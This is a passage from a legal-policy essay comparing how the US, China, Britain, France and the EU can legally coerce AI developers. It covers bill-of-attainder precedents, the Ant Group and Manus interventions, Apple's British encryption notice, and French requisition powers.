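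Kaspersky had also challenged an earlier Homeland Security directive to remove its software. The courts dismissed that suit because the statute covered more products and agencies than the directive, so overturning the directive would have gained the company nothing. Congress could likewise leave Anthropic with little benefit from its victory before Judge Lin. If a defence bill excluded Anthropic from federal work by name, it would hardly matter that Hegseth had misread Section 3252.

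Congress went further against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. Section 889 of the next defence bill barred agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and its competitor ZTE, and from contracting with companies that use it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Huawei v. United States* (2019) explains. Contractors therefore had to stop using the equipment even in work unrelated to the government. Hegseth tried to impose a similar ban on Anthropic's customers through a social-media post, with no statute authorising it.

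Huawei sued in March 2019, arguing that the law was a bill of attainder and violated due process and the separation of powers. Judge Amos Mazzant rejected the suit 349 days later in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. et al v. United States of America* (2020). Mazzant cited a congressional commission's finding that Chinese technology companies take direction from the Communist Party, according to Weber (2020) in *Judge rejects Huawei challenge to federal ban of its products*.

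TikTok faced a much heavier burden than either company, since the law threatened all its American business. The D.C. Circuit still found that the law was not a punishment, because ByteDance could sell the app at any time, even after the deadline, and bring it back to the American market. The judges saw the law as a way to prevent future harm rather than punish past misconduct.

### Equal protection and free speech

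TikTok also argued that Congress had treated it worse than similar companies. Its best precedent was *News America Publishing v. FCC* (1988), about a law that stopped Rupert Murdoch's company from getting more time to comply with limits on owning a newspaper and a television station in the same city. The D.C. Circuit struck the law down because it had hit one owner "with the precision of a laser beam" for no good reason. In TikTok's case, the government had reason enough to treat the company differently because it had identified two risks specific to the app: China could collect its users' data and could secretly manipulate what they saw.

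The Supreme Court considered only the free-speech claim, so the D.C. Circuit's rulings on attainder and equal protection are the highest authority from the case. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied. Because they relied on the danger to users' data, which is unrelated to what anyone says on TikTok, they applied only intermediate scrutiny. That test requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The justices stressed "the inherent narrowness" of their holding and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate consideration.

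Justice Gorsuch welcomed the Court's decision not to endorse the government's other argument, about manipulation. He wrote that what one person calls covert manipulation, another calls "editorial discretion". Congress would face this objection if it banned an AI model because it disliked the model's answers or refusals.

### If the company were American

If Congress forbade anyone to host the models of one named American AI company with a Chinese parent, the government could defend the law using the TikTok rulings almost unchanged. TikTok's operating company is also a California business, and the judges cared about who controlled it.

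Those rulings would be of little help to the government against a company with no owner in an adversary country. Foreign control was the special characteristic that justified singling TikTok out, and it let the judges compare the law with a century of limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters. It also meant that ByteDance could end the ban by selling TikTok. An American-owned developer has no foreign parent that could do the same, and a minority stake held by MGX would not change this because the Act does not treat the Emirates as an adversary.

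Congress would have to attach a condition other than a sale, such as repairing a flaw or giving officials a say in how the model runs. But the D.C. Circuit preferred a sale partly because a government power to stop TikTok would have involved officials in the daily operation of a communications platform, and the same concern would apply to a chatbot.

The government's best precedent would be *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). Congress had named President Nixon in a law taking custody of his papers and tapes, and the Supreme Court upheld it, calling him "a legitimate class of one" because his papers alone needed urgent protection. If only one company's model could break into hospital networks, Congress might plausibly make the same argument. The company would cite *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002), in which a federal appeals court in New York held that companies are protected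 against bills of attainder. The court struck down a state law that made an electricity company bear the costs of a shutdown at its nuclear plant after legislators blamed the company for the plant's failure. A law naming one company should therefore be much more likely to survive if it addresses a present danger than if it blames the company for something it has already done.

If the company's only offence were refusing to sell to the military, Congress could probably still stop federal agencies from buying its products, because under *Kaspersky* that counts as a customer's choice. But banning the company from selling to anyone would look like punishment, since taking Claude away from schools and accountants would not help equip the military.

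Congress could improve its chances by writing the ban to end once the company agreed to sell. In *Selective Service System v. Minnesota Public Interest Research Group* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld a law denying federal student aid to men who had not registered for the draft. The Court held that the law was not punishment because the men could register late and then get the aid. The company would reply that it could lift the ban only by changing a product that expresses its values. That argument would be strongest if the law required retraining. Angry remarks like those Judge Lin relied on would help the company less here, because courts rarely strike down an otherwise valid statute over legislators' motives.

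Leaving out the company's name wouldn't necessarily save such a law, because judges look at whom a law actually covers, as they did in *News America*, where the law didn't name Murdoch. If Congress set a computing power threshold that only one company met today but others would soon reach, a court would probably treat the law as a general rule. A law based on past conduct, such as refusing a Pentagon contract before March 2026, would probably count as naming the company, because it could never cover anyone new.

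### Slow to pass, hard to overturn

The TikTok bill became law in 50 days, but it had support from both parties and followed almost four years of attempts by the executive branch to act against the app. Courts had blocked a ban under IEEPA, and talks over the CFIUS case had stalled. The law then gave the company nine months to comply. A statute would have been too slow on the Friday in June when officials wanted Fable 5 offline within hours.

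In court, however, a clear statute leaves the company with few arguments. Anthropic could argue that it was not an "adversary" under Section 3252, and a developer could argue that the DPA doesn't cover retraining, but Congress can word a new statute to cover either case. The president then acts with Congress's approval, in the strongest of Jackson's three categories, and the major questions doctrine is satisfied. The D.C. Circuit also held that Congress need not make findings or compile a record as an agency must, so a judge would have no equivalent of the four-page memorandum to scrutinize. Only constitutional objections remain. One of them, the ban on bills of attainder, applies to legislatures, so a company named in a statute gains an argument that it would not normally have against an agency.

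### Bills of 2026 and the new Congress

The best-known AI bills of 2026 cover groups of companies. The AI Kill Switch Act responds to incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, but its thresholds would apply to any developer of similar size. Senator Sanders's plan to take half of each of the largest AI companies would affect only a few, and confiscation is a traditional punishment. He could answer that the plan is meant to share AI's profits with the public, which a court would probably accept as a purpose other than punishment.

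A ban on one named AI company would be easiest to pass as a few lines in the annual defence bill, which is how Congress passed the bans on Kaspersky and Huawei. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*, AI bills without support from both parties will probably need to be attached to a bill of this kind.

The November elections strengthened the demand for AI laws. An exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants her party to make a pause on advanced AI development its first priority, while Trump says he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence".

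Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out that they will lack the 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majorities to override a veto. A law to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms would now need Democratic votes, and a law against a company that Trump favours would need his signature. Either is unlikely unless an accident alarms both parties, as Chinese control of TikTok did.

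The new majorities will find it easier to investigate. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that they will examine how the Pentagon's relationships with frontier developers have influenced its purchasing. They could also use a spending bill to bar the Pentagon from funding the enforcement of Anthropic's exclusion. Trump could veto that bill, but he would also be vetoing the rest of the department's budget.

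## How other governments can coerce their own AI companies

The Chinese government rarely needs a new law to coerce an AI company, because its existing laws are broad and no court is likely to read them narrowly. Britain and France have independent courts, but their ministers have emergency powers over private property that go well beyond the powers that remain in the US Defense Production Act.

### China's laws

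China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and assist state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". This duty is broad enough to cover a request to supply a model, remove its usage restrictions or hand over its weights. The authorities can prosecute anyone who obstructs intelligence work, or detain them for up to 15 days. The law also requires people to keep intelligence work secret, so the lack of public cases doesn't show that officers rarely use it. The Chinese government denies that it makes companies hand over data held abroad. It has less need to demand weights than other governments, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models.

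Since August 2023, companies in China have had to register with the internet regulator before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Official testing standards require the model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. If the model produces illegal content, the company must correct it, for example by further training. Compulsory retraining, which would be legally doubtful under the DPA, is therefore routine in China, although there it mostly adds restrictions. The rules don't cover models that aren't offered to the public, so they give the regulator no clear power to halt a training run.

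The state also buys small "special management shares" in technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor acquired 1 per cent of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Company records show the stake and the board seat, but outsiders don't know how often the director has blocked a decision.

Chinese companies need a licence to export certain technologies. According to TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026), these include core AI algorithms, and sending data abroad may require a separate security assessment. Chinese law also lets the government stop citizens from leaving the country if their departure might harm national security.

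Much less is known about how Chinese officials use the travel law on AI researchers. In 2025 American newspapers reported that Chinese officials had told leading researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that DeepSeek was restricting some employees' travel. Neither report came with a published order, and a company might restrict travel on its own to protect its secrets or please officials.

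### Ant Group and Manus

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was about to raise more than $34 billion in the largest stock-market listing in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November and published draft rules on online lending the same day. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, citing the meeting and the change in regulation.

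The regulators had a real concern, because Ant arranged huge numbers of loans but kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books, which left banks with most of the risk. But they had known this for a long time, and the timing of the suspension suggests that the speech mattered. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi had personally ordered the suspension, which the government has not confirmed. Ant did not sue. It restructured its business, Ma gave up control, and in 2023 regulators fined the company about $1 billion.

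Manus is an AI agent, a program that browses the web and writes reports for its users. A Chinese team founded the company behind it, Butterfly Effect, which moved its headquarters to Singapore in summer 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). On 29 December the company announced that it was joining Meta. Ten days later China's commerce ministry said it was assessing the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*.

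On 27 April 2026, 119 days after the announcement, China's main planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the decision was a single sentence that gave no reasons and referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any particular company. It was the first publicly confirmed use of China's foreign-investment review to undo an international AI deal, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026).

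Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks officials feared losing technology, data and engineers to an American competitor. He argues that they disregarded the Singapore address because the technology and the people had come from China. Two affiliated companies in Beijing were also still active. Officials did not explain their decision, but Zhou's inference is reasonable. The US government would probably react similarly if a leading American developer moved to Singapore and then sold itself to a Chinese buyer.

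Lee (2026) reports in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. In August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again and told some users that it would delete data they had created since the purchase. Neither company appears to have gone to court. A suit would have had almost no chance of success, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes lawful security-review decisions final.

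Chinese police couldn't enforce the order at Meta's headquarters in California. But Meta had received more than $18 billion in revenue from Chinese advertisers in 2024, and the founders of Manus had reasons to keep returning to China. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the authorities had barred two of them from leaving the country during the review. If that unconfirmed report is right, the travel ban may have put more pressure on the company than the investment law did.

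### British notices

Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* allows two kinds of order that might affect an AI company. Both apply to telecommunications operators, which the Act defines broadly enough to include most online services and probably chatbots.

A national security notice can require an operator in the United Kingdom to take any steps a minister considers necessary for national security, including providing "services or facilities" to help an intelligence service. On its face, this would let the minister order Google DeepMind's London offices to supply a model. The notice might also cover a version without usage restrictions, since the Act has no provision on the operator's usual terms. The minister would be less likely to obtain the weights permanently, because British judges are reluctant to let general wording in a statute override property rights.

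A technical capability notice has the narrower purpose of making sure a company can carry out surveillance warrants. It can require the company to remove encryption the company has applied. A chatbot provider might have to keep users' conversations in a form it could read and hand over.

Before issuing either notice, the minister must consult the company, consider the cost and feasibility of the work, and get approval from a senior judge called a Judicial Commissioner. The company must then keep the notice secret unless the minister permits disclosure. It can ask the minister to review the notice and doesn't have to comply during the review, but it must not make changes that would weaken the government's existing access. Computer Weekly's *Apple's appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK's encryption 'backdoor'* explains that the company's last resort is the Investigatory Powers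 Tribunal, which can hear cases partly in secret. The minister enforces a notice by asking a court for an injunction.

### Apple's encryption

According to leaks published in February 2025, the home secretary had ordered Apple to provide access to cloud backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that leaves Apple without the key. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that month instead of weakening it, and took the case to the tribunal in March. The Home Office asked to keep the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April.

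The American government objected to the order because it might expose Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times then reported that ministers had issued another notice in September. Singh writes in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* that this notice applied only to users in Britain. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026, according to the tribunal's latest judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

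That judgment, of 19 November 2026, allows the parties to confirm publicly that Apple has received a notice. The Home Office had argued that confirmation would damage national security, but the judges found that officials had already authorised briefings to newspapers and let Apple brief senior members of the US administration. They also noted that anyone could learn of the notice by asking Google's chatbot (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

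The contents of the notice are still secret, and the tribunal expects to hear the main case in the first half of 2027. Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds, and the tribunal can decide two of them entirely in public. One concerns interception outside the United Kingdom. The other concerns whether ministers can use these notices to regulate the security a company offers its customers, which would matter to any AI company that encrypts its users' conversations.

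The Home Office argues that investigators of terrorism and child abuse need access to data when they have lawful authority. Apple replies that criminals and foreign spies could exploit any deliberate weakness. British users have been without the feature for almost two years, and the tribunal has not yet decided whether ministers had the power to demand access.

### British emergency regulations

If a rogue model were damaging hospitals or power stations, British ministers could use the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* to make emergency regulations with almost the same force as an Act of Parliament. The Act's section on the *Scope of emergency regulations* expressly allows the government to requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation". Ministers could use such regulations to stop a training run, take over a data centre or seize a copy of the weights.

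The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and a dispute over contract terms would fall far short of that test. Ministers must also declare that the regulations are proportionate and respect human rights. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can also strike them down. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* describes the regulations as a last resort, and no government has made any, even during the pandemic.

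### France and the European Commission

Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models, is based in France. In August 2023 the French parliament rewrote the requisition chapter of the defence code, parts of which dated from an 1877 law. The cabinet can now requisition any person, company, property or service needed to counter a present or foreseeable threat to the population, the country's territory, its institutions or activities essential to national life. It can also do so to meet France's defence commitments to its allies.

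The government must first show that no other adequate means are available in time, which would be hard if Mistral were willing to sign a contract. Mistral already works with the French armed forces and lets customers run its models on their own machines, so a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon is less likely.

If Mistral refused, the law would clearly cover an order to supply its existing service. It would probably also cover an order to hand over the model weights, since it applies to property in general. The French power, unlike the DPA, also covers people's labour, so ministers could order Mistral's engineers to retrain a model.

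In France, refusing a requisition can lead to five years in prison and a fine of €500,000. The company would get compensation for its direct losses but not for lost profits, so a French court would probably award much less for a copy of the weights than an American developer would claim.

Mistral could ask an administrative judge for emergency protection of its fundamental freedoms, and the judge would have to rule within 48 hours. The judge can intervene only if the government's action is seriously and obviously illegal, so the procedure wouldn't help much against a decree of merely doubtful legality. But it is fast enough to correct a blatant abuse before a company loses many customers.

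Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had separate powers over Mistral and over foreign developers that sell in the European Union. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate the model. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

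The Commission can challenge the decision to put a model on the market, but the Act mostly doesn't cover research before release, so it would be a weak basis for halting a training run. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military or national-security purposes, so the French army can't use it to get a product from Mistral. A developer could ask the EU's courts to annul a Commission decision, but would have to obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspended it.

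### Comparison with the United States

| Demand | China | United Kingdom | France and the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the product | Duty to assist intelligence work | National security notice, if the company counts as a telecommunications operator | Requisition of services |
| Supply it without usage restrictions | The same duty, with no clear limit | Possibly the same notice | Requisition, including of engineers |
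| Hand over weights or know-how | The same duty, though many developers publish weights | Emergency regulations | Requisition of property, or Commission access for evaluation only |
| Halt training or release | Registration rules for public release; informal pressure for training | Emergency regulations | Commission order for a released model; possibly requisition of a data centre for training |

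All these governments can control exports and screen investments, and France can also require companies to prioritise defence contracts, much as the Pentagon does with rated orders. The American deemed-export rule, which can treat a conversation with a foreign colleague in the office as an export, is less common. China's export-control law has something similar, but Britain and France have no general rule of this kind. British ministers, like the US government, can bar suppliers from public contracts on security grounds, but the Pentagon's use of such a power against a domestic company over openly stated contract terms has no obvious British or French parallel.

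The United States also lacks some powers that its allies have. No federal statute grants powers as broad as French requisition or British emergency regulations, and no American agency has explicit power to order a general-purpose model off the market, as the European Commission does. If American officials had a clear but limited power to suspend a model, they might have less reason to use export controls, as Commerce did in June, but they could also abuse that power.

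The largest difference between China and the other countries is that the others have independent courts. Anthropic won an injunction 17 days after it sued, while Ant and Manus apparently never sued. But Apple had a serious legal argument, an independent tribunal and the support of the American government, and still waited two years for a ruling. British law partly makes up for such delays by requiring a judge to approve a notice before it takes effect, a protection Anthropic did not have in February or June.

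Moving abroad gives a company only limited protection from its home government. Manus moved before it found an American buyer, and China still undid the sale. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* notes that China's securities regulator is also pushing companies to list their Chinese entities directly instead of using offshore holding companies. An American developer would have more to move than Manus did, including data centres, chips and thousands of staff. The US Commerce Department could restrict the export of its weights by letter before the move was complete.

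A company has more bargaining power against a foreign government than against its own. Apple could withdraw one feature from Britain while keeping it elsewhere, and the US government took its side. Anthropic could not have withdrawn from the United States in the same way, and no foreign government was likely to get Anthropic's exclusion lifted.
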